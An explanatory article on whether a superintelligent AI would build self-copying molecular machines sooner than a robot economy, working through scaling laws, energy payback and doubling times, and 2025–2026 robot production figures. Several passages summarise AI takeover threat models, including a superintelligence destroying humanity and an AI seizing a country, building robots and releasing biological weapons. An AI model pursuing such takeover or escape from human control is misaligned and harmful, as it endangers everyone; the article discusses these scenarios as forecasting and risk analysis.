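# Would superintelligent AI produce molecular machines sooner than a human-scale robot economy?

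## The question and the main answers

Molecular nanotechnology is proposed manufacturing in which machines with every atom in its intended place would make many kinds of products, including more such machines. Nobody has built such a system. Some engineers have argued since the 1980s that physics permits it, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now expect a superintelligent AI to work out how to build one. Others think it would have to rely on ordinary robots for years first, or that machines of this kind will never work.

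The boldest prediction is that a superintelligence with the use of one biology laboratory would need only a short run of experiments to make a microscopic factory that runs on sunlight and air and doubles in number every hour. The copies would join into larger structures, such as power plants, and the humanoid robots people had been building would become much less important. Most of this scenario appears in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. They add that their book does not depend on this scenario, since they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without such technology.

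Whether molecular machines would come sooner than a human-scale robot economy depends on chemistry, energy and how far thought can replace experiment. It also depends on how people define the terms, which varies a good deal in this debate.

### Terms and sizes

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasts instead assume very large numbers of AIs that only match top experts, and conclusions about this weaker kind may not apply to the stronger. Human-scale robots are humanoid and industrial robots, from centimetres to metres in size. The term also covers the factories that make them.

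"Nanotechnology" ordinarily means almost any work at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), much of it on materials and coatings. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, notes that the US government's broad definition includes carbon nanotubes, scanning tunnelling microscopes and DNA origami, the folding of DNA strands into designed shapes. None of these allows programmable manufacturing of large objects. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made the word popular, meant something much narrower. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler 2023), a later edition of his first book, classes both flint-chipping and the machining of aluminium as "bulk technology" because they handle atoms in large groups, and uses "nanotechnology" for control over individual atoms and molecules. The full name, "molecular nanotechnology", avoids the confusion, as does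 "atomically precise manufacturing", which means the same thing.

The central operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds at chosen sites by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a tool that approaches a surface, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws, recharges and returns, repeating the cycle until the part is complete. A nanofactory would combine millions of these production lines in a box that might fit on a desk. It would take in electricity, cooling and simple molecules such as propane or acetylene, and make large products, including another nanofactory. The favoured material is diamondoid, a word nanotechnology advocates use for any stiff covalent solid resembling diamond, including silicon carbide and sapphire, though chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

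A microrobot is a machine between about a micrometre (a thousand nanometres) and a millimetre across that can move or act. It need not be atomically precise or able to copy itself. A swimming device of this size made in a chip factory would qualify.

Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* gives the width of an atom as about a third of a nanometre, so a humanoid robot is roughly five billion atoms tall. The table lists rounded sizes for things between the two. The "assembler" in the table is a molecular device Drexler imagined, which would be both a robot arm and a factory.

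| Object | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Atom | 0.3 nanometres |
| Planetary gear designed by Drexler (about 3,500 atoms, never built) | 4 nanometres |
| Drexler's assembler (a million atoms, never built) | 20 nanometres, if packed as densely as diamond |
| Ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine | 20 to 30 nanometres |
| Small alga | 1 micrometre |
| Human red blood cell | 7 micrometres |
| Microrobot | 1 micrometre to 1 millimetre |
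| Humanoid robot | 1.5 to 1.8 metres |

A self-copying system is a machine, or a set of machines and factories, that can make a copy of itself from raw materials and energy. An alga can copy itself on its own in less than a day. A robot probably would not copy itself on its own. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts a whole array of factories, each making parts for the others' machines, that can copy itself only as a collective.

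The closure of such a system is the share of its own parts that it can make without outside supply. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay about self-copying machines, points out that a machine shop can make most of the components of another shop. He guesses that this would take around five years, and that the shop would still have to buy its electronics, high-speed steel, diamond powder and maybe bearings. Once its stocks of bought parts run out, even a system with 95 percent closure can grow only as fast as somebody delivers the other 5 percent.

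### Three meanings of "faster"

Someone who says that molecular machines would arrive faster than robots may be talking about any of these:

- the time until the first working self-copying system exists (call it *T*);
- the doubling time after that, meaning how long the system takes to double its number or mass (*D*);
- the time until it outproduces everything else.

The last of these follows from the others plus a starting mass. If a system begins with mass *M* at time *T* and doubles steadily, it reaches some larger mass *X* at

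*T* + *D* × log₂(*X*/*M*).

Some invented numbers show how a robot economy could lose a ten-year lead within about three months. Suppose it starts today with a million tonnes of self-copying machinery and doubles every year, reaching about a billion tonnes in ten years. Suppose also that the first molecular machine appears only then, weighing a trillionth of a gram, and that the total mass of such machines doubles every hour. To match the robots' mass, they must grow by a factor of 10²⁷, which takes about 90 doublings, or under four days. If they doubled once a day instead, they would need about three months.

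The formula generously assumes a constant doubling time, complete closure, and as much energy and raw material as the machines can use. It also measures mass rather than usefulness, and a billion tonnes of algae could not replace an industrial economy. Forethought similarly argues that, to sustain growth that people would value, self-copying machines must be complex enough to make, directly or indirectly, all the other machines of a modern economy.

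Still, the two camps often talk past each other because their timelines depend on different quantities. If molecular machines double every hour, nearly all the uncertainty about when they would take over is about *T*, the date of the first one. For robots that double in a year or so, the doubling time accounts for much of the wait. A short doubling time is therefore poor evidence of an early start. Forethought uses fruit fly populations, which can double in days, to judge how fast machines could multiply in the limit. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts such comparisons as proof that physical things can double very fast but calls them weak evidence on their own. The flies' breeding rate also gives no indication of how long an AI would need to design a fly.

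### Where the idea came from

In a 1959 talk to the American Physical Society, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) imagined a chain of remote-controlled hands. An operator would use full-size hands to make ten sets at quarter scale, each of those would make ten more at one-sixteenth scale, and so on. He calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He then asked what people could make if they could arrange atoms one by one, and said he saw nothing in the principles of physics to rule this out.

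Feynman's tiny factories did not copy themselves, though. Each generation of mechanical hands made a smaller one under outside control, and he warned of "a very long and very difficult program". The audience seems to have been baffled. One listener recalled that the physicists in the room feared the talk's title meant there were plenty of lousy jobs in physics, according to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010).

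Drexler (1986), in *Engines of creation*, made self-copying central to his idea and tied it to artificial intelligence from the start, with microscopic computers controlling tiny mechanisms. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his description of the assembler as a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts that carry parts between molecular machines and arms on the outside that build replicas of the whole. An advanced model might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts, averaging about a hundred atoms each.

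Drexler made the technical case later, in a 1991 MIT doctoral thesis under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and then in a textbook, *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992). The book treats molecules as mechanical parts and analyzes how heat, quantum uncertainty, damage and energy loss would affect them. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed the scheme, and Drexler replied in their *Drexler Smalley Debate* that he proposed to position reactive molecules, not to manipulate individual atoms. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) wrote up, Drexler described a route that begins with devices that guide the bonding of biomolecules or other small building blocks, rather than with diamond. Engineers would use these to build more capable devices, and eventually dry nanofactories that work with hard materials.

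Forecasts of molecular manufacturing have slipped. An early MIT Technology Review article, *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, placed its products "a few decades away", and the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped for complex medical nanorobots perhaps by the 2020s. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. These forecasts were about human researchers, so the misses are only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but they do suggest that people who find the physics persuasive tend to underestimate how hard the engineering is.

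Writers on AI risk took up molecular nanotechnology because it filled a gap in their argument. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips, unless it already had its own industry. Machines that build whatever is needed out of air and sunlight would provide that industry quickly and, at first, unnoticed. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says that Yudkowsky's version of the threat, which typically starts with proteins made to order, depends largely on such machines. It offers an alternative in which the AI takes over a country, builds a robotic infrastructure there and only then releases biological weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares have partly moved away from the older picture. If Anyone Builds It explains that the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out general-purpose atomically precise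 manufacturing.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, asks when a population of AIs could survive and keep growing without any humans. This milestone doesn't specify a technology, so the AIs could reach it with robots or with much smaller machines.

### Four answers

Four positions on the order of arrival recur in this literature.

- Molecular machines come first. If Anyone Builds It treats their design as mostly a problem for thought and expects the testing phase to be fairly short. Cotra, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, expects technologies on the level of molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs begins inventing.
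- Robots come first and molecular machines later. This is the three-stage forecast that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make in *The Industrial Explosion*, where AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated robot factories, and reaches nanotechnology at the end. The title refers to the accelerating growth in physical production that begins once machines build the machines that build machines.
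- Biological machines come first, because living things already copy themselves. In the discussion of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one commenter proposes large "biorobots" under remote AI control, grown by an industry that doubles every one to three days as some small animals do. Cotra, in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, can imagine laboratory work that leads to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines.
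- General molecular machines are not feasible, or are decades away even with AI. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* holds that the engineering obstacles to an assembler may prove insurmountable in practice. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra's opponent in their debate, grants that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but finds it plausible that this would need a new paradigm and decades of development.

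Part of the disagreement is about the AI rather than the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind AI that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots would first multiply with today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI labour. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. Both count from the present, so the gap between their forecasts also reflects disagreement about how soon very capable AI will exist.

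Epoch AI proposes asking how long a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would need to build molecular nanotechnology. If they could do it in a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, the result would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might succeed where expert-level AIs failed. In July 2026, Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of this type for any technology, Damon Binder's analysis of solar power.

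## Why smaller machines can copy themselves faster, and what energy allows

The prediction that molecular machines would double every hour starts from simple mechanics. If a machine shrinks while its parts keep moving at the same speed, each movement takes less time because it covers less distance. Friction and heat reduce this gain, and a machine that runs on sunlight can't copy itself faster than it collects the energy for the copy.

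### The scaling argument

Drexler makes the argument in an early chapter of *Nanosystems* on classical scaling laws. Suppose a robot arm of length *L* swings its tip at speed *v*. Each swing covers a distance proportional to *L*, so the number of swings per second is proportional to *v*/*L*. At the same tip speed, an arm a tenth as long makes ten times as many swings per second.

Smaller parts can move as fast as larger ones because the strength of the material limits their speed, and that limit doesn't depend on size. A part's mass is proportional to *L*³. Reversing its direction within a distance of about *L* takes an acceleration of about *v*²/*L*, so the force is proportional to *L*³ × *v*²/*L*, or *L*²*v*². The cross-section that carries this force is proportional to *L*², so the stress is proportional only to *v*². This scaling assumes the same stress, shape and speed at every size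 (Rintamaki, 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*).

If each swing moves a workpiece weighing a fixed fraction of the arm's weight, output per second is proportional to *L*³ × *v*/*L*. Dividing by the arm's mass, which is also proportional to *L*³, gives *v*/*L*. At a given *v*, a kilogram of small arms therefore handles more material per second than a kilogram of large ones, in inverse proportion to their length. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler again ties the productivity of machines to how often they repeat their cycle.

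| | 1-metre arm | 100-nanometre arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tip speed (assumed) | 1 metre per second | 1 metre per second |
| Swings per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Load per swing (assumed) | 1 percent of the arm's mass | 1 percent of the arm's mass |
| Time to move its own mass | 100 seconds | 10 microseconds |

An arm that builds from single atoms gains even more by shrinking, because its load stays the same while the arm gets lighter. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology uses the example of a scanning probe microscope, an instrument with a fine tip that can move single atoms. A typical one weighs two kilograms, measures about 10 centimetres and carries out ten automated operations a second. At one carbon atom per operation, it would need 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 million billion years, to deposit its own mass. (The Center's answer is about twenty times longer, apparently because of an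 arithmetic error.) Making the instrument ten times smaller makes it a thousand times lighter and ten times quicker, so the time falls by a factor of 10,000. At 100 nanometres, the time would be ten seconds.

The first machine would get little of this benefit. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Robert Freitas expected the first simple assembler to be a large device, perhaps a modified scanning probe microscope with several heads. The people or AIs building the first small machines would therefore have to start with slow tools.

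Natural molecular machines are also much slower than the rule allows. If Anyone Builds It illustrates the speed of small machines with kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres long, so kinesin covers less than two thousandths of a millimetre per second, over half a million times slower than the arms in the table. A person walking takes about two steps a second, so kinesin steps only about a hundred times as often despite being tens of millions of times smaller.

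Kinesin doesn't refute the rule, because it works in water and depends on fuel molecules that drift into it, whereas designs for nanofactories usually assume a vacuum and a steady power supply. Some evidence from artificial devices supports the rule. Rintamaki notes that the probes of atomic force microscopes, which feel a surface with a tiny vibrating lever, can resonate at hundreds of millions of cycles a second. However, this motion is mostly up and down, and precise sideways control is slower.

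### Drexler's desktop factory

Drexler applied the rule to a whole manufacturing system. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the system weighs about a kilogram, takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes an object of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. Molecular mills, which work like conveyor belts, make blocks up to a micrometre wide. Arms then join the blocks into larger and larger pieces. The system has ten stages, and the bigger machines work at lower frequencies. Rintamaki gives the waste heat as about 1.1 kilowatts. If the system could make every one of its own components, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

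The hour looks plausible given the number of arms needed. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Drexler's arm performs about a million operations a second, so at one atom per operation, placing all those atoms in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms. Rintamaki estimates that each arm contains four million atoms, so together they would weigh about a gram. That leaves 999 grams for mills, pipes, motors, computers and the larger assembly machines, or for many more arms if they turned out to be slow. Even at a million atoms a second, a single arm would take more than a billion years to build a gram, as *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out.

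The energy figure is more optimistic. Giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat for an hour comes to about 4 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product. Freitas and Merkle calculate that the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 MJ of glucose energy to make each kilogram of new cells. They cite an estimate from *Nanosystems* of about 0.1 MJ for mills that waste almost nothing, and put the upper end of their range at about 100 MJ. Heat given off doesn't exactly equal energy used, because the feedstock brings in chemical energy and the product keeps some of it. Still, a desktop factory no more efficient than a bacterium would need about 13 kilowatts to make a kilogram in Drexler's hour.

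He also sketched a much simpler "minimal" assembler, with about a hundred moving parts and 20 million atoms. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would perform some 200 operations a second and take about a day to build something as complex as itself. That estimate is also consistent, because 20 million operations, one per atom, would take 28 hours at that rate. The copying times for Drexler's own designs therefore range from about an hour to about a day.

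Rintamaki thinks the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, but doubts the one-hour estimate. It assumes that Drexler found most of the ways such machines lose energy to friction, but later work on mechanical computers of this size found losses he had missed. Small losses in motors, gearboxes and sensors might compound. Mark Friedenbach, one of Rintamaki's readers, objected that the extra losses in computers made of sliding rods wouldn't apply to motors or gearboxes. Rintamaki replied that friction in nanomachines is still poorly understood and that only experiments will settle the question. The US National Research Council came to much the same view of molecular manufacturing in a 2006 review quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration. The reviewers found attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies difficult to predict, and knew of no verifiable experiments that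 would support a prediction.

### Where small size stops helping

Heat is the most general problem. Power per unit of volume rises as 1/*L*, just as output does, so a cubic centimetre packed with 100-nanometre machines running at full speed would handle 100,000 times as much power as a single machine filling the same space. Drexler calculated that his electric motors could deliver more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. At that rate, about 100 cubic metres of them would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He added, in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, that cooling presumably rules out running even one cubic metre of them steadily.

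Drexler proposed removing the heat by pumping a coolant full of tiny packaged ice particles through branching channels. By Rintamaki's account, each cubic metre of coolant would absorb 120 MJ as the ice melted, and Drexler thought it could cool a cubic centimetre of machinery giving off 100 kilowatts. That would take about 0.8 litres of coolant every second, more than 800 times the machinery's own volume. The desktop factory would need only about 9 millilitres a second.

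Running the machines slowly would be simpler. If drag increases in proportion to speed, the power lost to it increases with the square of speed, so a machine running at a tenth of the speed produces a tenth as much and gives off a hundredth of the heat. Designers would probably give up part of the 1/*L* advantage to reduce heat.

Wear gets worse too. Losing a nanometre of material makes no difference to a centimetre-wide bearing but would ruin a ten-nanometre one. Sticking also becomes a bigger problem, because the attraction between surfaces shrinks more slowly than inertia, which shrinks with volume. Ordinary magnetic motors stop being practical because magnetic force falls as *L*⁴, faster than the mass it must move, according to *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems*, a set of course notes based on Drexler's chapter. Drexler's motors use electric charge instead. The notes also warn that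 these scaling laws treat matter as continuous and may fail at a few nanometres. Rintamaki would almost give up continuum models at this scale, even though the alternatives need far more computing.

Thermal motion also makes the tip of an arm jitter by about √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*), where *k* is the arm's stiffness, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a jitter of 0.02 nanometres, which is small compared with the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms. A stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre gives 0.2 nanometres, enough to put an atom in the wrong place. An arm that is scaled down without changing shape loses stiffness in proportion to its size, so Drexler designed short, thick arms.

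In a popular account from 1991, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he expected error rates as low as one in a trillion and large products with "just a few atoms out of place". In a kilogram of carbon, that rate would misplace 50 trillion atoms. Even the rate of one in 10¹⁵ that Freitas and Merkle cite for mature assemblers would misplace 50 billion. A factory of this size would therefore have to keep working with many faulty parts. The minimal assembler could tolerate a much higher error rate. At one error in 100 million operations, a 20-million-atom copy would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about four copies in five would have none.

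The smallest parts aren't always the most reliable, either. As a device shrinks, its chance of misreading a control signal rises exponentially, as Freitas and Merkle explain, though radiation becomes less likely to damage it. Drexler assumes that a broken part fails at once and in an obvious way. Rintamaki finds this reasonable for a few thousand atoms, but worries that in a large system some faults could develop slowly and go unnoticed.

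Small size does help with supplies, as Forethought points out, because small objects have more surface for their volume and so can absorb more material per unit of mass. Freitas and Merkle also report a conjecture that a self-copying machine is most efficient when its parts are about as big as its supplies. A robot with one-centimetre parts would waste time assembling them from micrometre-sized pieces, so on this view a machine that builds from molecules should have molecular parts. But a desktop factory packs its small machines into a large block, and those in the middle are far from the surface where supplies enter. Drexler proposed solving this with a folded intake, much like the lining of the gut.

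### What living things can show

Small animals live faster than large ones for similar reasons. A warm animal sheds heat through its skin, so the power it can sustain is proportional to *L*², while the food its stomach can hold is proportional to *L*³. The time between meals is therefore proportional to *L*, as *What can we learn from scaling* derives.

Reproduction follows the same general pattern. The figures below for fruit flies and rats come from Forethought, and the figure for algae comes from Binder (2026), *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Damon Binder is a physicist by training who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to the page for *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's podcast interview about his research.

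| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 20 minutes |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | a couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a tiny floating plant | one to a few days |
| Fruit flies | days |
| Rats | about six weeks |

Forethought originally called days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could multiply. One reader objected that it ought to be a lower bound, because evolution doesn't find the best possible design and nobody thinks the speed of a cheetah limits the speed of a robot. Tom Davidson replied that doubling quickly isn't enough, since fruit flies may not be strong or clever enough to rebuild an economy. But he agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term and said the estimate could be off in either direction.

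Bacteria can copy themselves from simple chemicals in 20 minutes, and there is no obvious reason a designed machine couldn't be quicker, but no organism builds power stations or chip factories. Smaller organisms tend to reproduce faster, but this trend may not carry over to factories. J. Storrs Hall, whose analysis Freitas and Merkle draw on, found that designs for nanofactories scale differently from living things.

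Separating growth from construction might get around Davidson's objection. Forethought suggests that tiny machines could multiply first, then stop and build more complex ones, either automatically or on instructions from an AI. The hybrids of biology and large machines proposed in *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* would grow in a similar way, from fast-doubling "spores". Construction would still take time. If the spores needed two days to multiply and then two months to turn themselves into a factory, multiplying faster would hardly shorten the total time.

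### The energy limit

Any self-copying system also has to pay for its copies in energy. Take a solar collector that needs *E* joules to make each square metre and captures *P* watts per square metre. Its energy payback time is

*τ* = *E*/*P*.

If all the captured energy goes into making more collectors, their total area *A* grows at a rate of *A*/*τ*. The growth is exponential, with a doubling time of *τ* × ln 2, or about 0.69*τ*.

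The inputs in the next table are assumptions chosen to show the effect of mass. They don't describe real products.

| | Heavy panel | Thin film |
|---|---|---|
| Mass per square metre (assumed) | 20 kilograms | 1 gram |
| Energy to make a kilogram (assumed) | 100 MJ | 100 MJ |
| Average power captured per square metre (assumed) | 40 watts | 20 watts |
| Energy payback time | 1.6 years | 1.4 hours |
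| Doubling time | 1.1 years | 58 minutes |

The film captures only half as much power, but it contains 20,000 times less material, so it doubles 10,000 times faster. Both doubling times also assume that all the energy goes into building new collectors. Davidson observes that people today consume about 80 percent of economic output and reinvest 20 percent. If the same share of energy went into new collectors, both doubling times would be five times longer.

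The formula fits duckweed fairly well. If a mat has 30 grams of dry matter per square metre, each gram holds 17 kilojoules, and the plants store 2 percent of average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, the payback time is about a day and a half and the doubling time is about one day. That is near the fast end of duckweed's actual doubling times, although the inputs are rough.

At one doubling an hour, a square metre of the thin film could in principle cover all the land on Earth in two days, but it would have trouble spreading that fast. For a round patch with a radius of 1,000 kilometres to keep doubling, its edge would have to advance about 350 kilometres an hour. Growth would slow well before the patch reached that size unless wind or aircraft carried the machines ahead.

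### A solar system that doubles in weeks

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, according to the studies Binder compares. Using tables of what each US industry buys from the others, he calculates 1.6 years for an electricity sector built on large solar farms. Much of a panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder reasons that when the whole supply doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself, so he designed one to last a year.

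The resulting solar sheet resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out across the ground, where steel staples hold it down. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that absorbs light strongly. A square metre takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts on average over day and night. Counting only the sheet, it generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours.

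Factories also need power at night, and often far from where the sun shines most. With batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. Nearly two thirds of this goes on cables, converters, pylons and other electrical equipment. The smelters and other plants that make all these things take energy to build as well, and an economy that grows faster has less time to spread that cost over. For this version of the system, Binder's growth rate *g*, per day, satisfies

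*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1,

where the term with 154 accounts for the plants. Solving it gives about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to build the plants and process materials makes it 16. Across his four versions, with or without storage and long-distance lines, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

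The design has some weak spots. It needs abundant robot labour, and perovskite cells that nobody yet makes on anything like this scale. A catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year, but experiments have shown it lasting only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, while the world uses about 18 terawatts today. Binder thinks seawater could supply the iodine and other cell designs could do without caesium.

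In Binder's model of the US economy with robots in place of workers, even free energy raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck.

Binder left atomically precise manufacturing out of his design but thinks it would run into the same limits. Atomic precision can't make a battery hold more energy than its chemical bonds allow. He therefore expects that a nanotechnological economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country would need weeks to double its energy supply, like his own system. If it used power where and when it collected it, the thickness of its collectors would limit how fast it could double, and he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

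Several days is still much longer than an hour, mostly because of the energy needed to make the material around the two perovskite layers. The layers themselves weigh under 5 grams per square metre and take about 0.29 MJ to make, which they would generate in two hours. The rest of the sheet carries current, keeps out water and prevents tearing. The fastest algae also double in a couple of hours, but as Binder notes, they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances.

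Sunlight provides enough energy for a microscopic factory to double every hour, but only if the factory is very light for its area. At 20 watts per square metre and 50 to 100 MJ per kilogram, the whole machine, including everything it uses to copy itself, can weigh only one or two grams for each square metre of sunlight. That is equivalent to a layer one or two micrometres thick, about the width of a small alga. A thicker machine would take longer to double or need another source of energy.

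Drexler's desktop factory is much thicker than that. Sunlight falling on a 20-centimetre square would give it less than 2 watts, but it gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat. Supplying that much power would take about 28 square metres of Binder's sheeting, weighing 2.7 kilograms. If the factory had to make the sheeting as well as its own parts, at a kilogram an hour, each copy would take nearly four hours. If every kilogram of output needed 41 MJ, as Binder's sheeting does with current processes, the factory would need ten times as much sheeting and over a day per copy. A factory plugged into an existing power grid could copy itself in an hour until its copies had used up the spare electricity.

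### Heat as a limit and a warning

Machines that run on the chemical energy stored in materials such as wood or oil aren't limited by the rate at which sunlight arrives, but they do have to get rid of heat. If they doubled every hour and used 100 MJ to build each new kilogram, each kilogram of machines would give off up to 19 kilowatts of heat, so they couldn't gather in a dense mass without elaborate cooling.

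Freitas applied this kind of reasoning to "grey goo", the fear that runaway self-copying machines would consume the living world. Rintamaki summarizes Freitas's paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as arguing that such an outbreak is possible but would release so much heat that people could easily detect and prevent it.

A rough calculation supports his claim for a fast, global outbreak. Suppose the machines converted 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry plant and animal matter, which is roughly all there is, and released 100 MJ per kilogram. The total would be 10²³ joules, about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in a week or two. If they finished in that time, they would double the heat the planet has to get rid of. To keep the extra heat down to 1 percent of incoming sunlight, they would have to take two or three years.

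Early on, the heat would be much harder to notice. A tonne of machines that doubled once a day, using the same energy per kilogram, would give off about 800 kilowatts, comparable to a large office building, and could be scattered over a whole forest. Detecting an outbreak might not leave time to stop it, since a population that doubles daily grows from 1 percent of its final size to all of it within a week. Machines that ran on sunlight would be even harder to detect by their heat, because most of the energy they released would have heated the ground anyway. An observer would do better to look for a change in the ground's colour.

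## How fast human-scale robots could multiply

Factories already build human-scale robots, though these can't match the cycle speeds of tiny machines. The robots don't yet copy themselves, which would require them to take over every job involved in making robots, from mining ore to building chip factories. Estimates of how fast a robot economy could double are therefore based on data from human-run industry.

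### Robots in late 2026

Factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, it valued a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion, or very roughly $30,000 per robot.

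Humanoid robots are much rarer and harder to count. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in their Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
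| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | over 40,000 (China only) |

The IDC count comes from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), and the highest count comes from Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The other three are in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ partly because they define "humanoid" differently. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August, not counting its wheeled models, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

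In 2025, Forethought put the number of humanoids ever made at under 100,000, including about 46,000 of SoftBank's Pepper and Nao robots. Those 46,000 plus the 2025 estimate and IDC's count come to nearly 90,000 by mid-2026, so the total has probably passed 100,000 since then.

Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. Forethought's figures for 2025 ranged from $30,000 to $150,000 per humanoid. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1, and Tesla reportedly hopes to cut the price of its adult-sized Optimus to $20,000.

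Few of these robots do productive work. Yang Liang (2026) reports in the Chinese news outlet DoNews that more than 60 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes a shortage of training data as a major bottleneck. Language models learned from text that was already online, but robots need recordings of touch, precise motion and contact with objects, which are slow and expensive to collect.

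Binder expects better AI to solve most of this, because an AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can do skilled work with a competent operator. He adds that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks, which are worse than today's robot hands. Lee, the sceptic in Cotra and Lee's debate, doubts that humanoids are anywhere close to replacing people. Binder's examples suggest that control is the main obstacle for many jobs, but they are weaker evidence on whether a robot could work around the clock for years without a human mechanic.

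### Building the first millions

The first robots able to do most manual work wouldn't need to build their own factories, because people could convert existing ones. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the 90 million cars the world makes each year, which together weigh about 135 million tonnes. If half of that mass went into 80-kilogram robots instead, factories would make about 840 million robots a year.

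But robots need parts that cars don't. Denain and Rivière found that the tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong movement. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Todd's 840 million robots would need about 1,700 times as many. Gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips, though, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped.

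Building new factories also takes time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Western countries usually need two years or more, but could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

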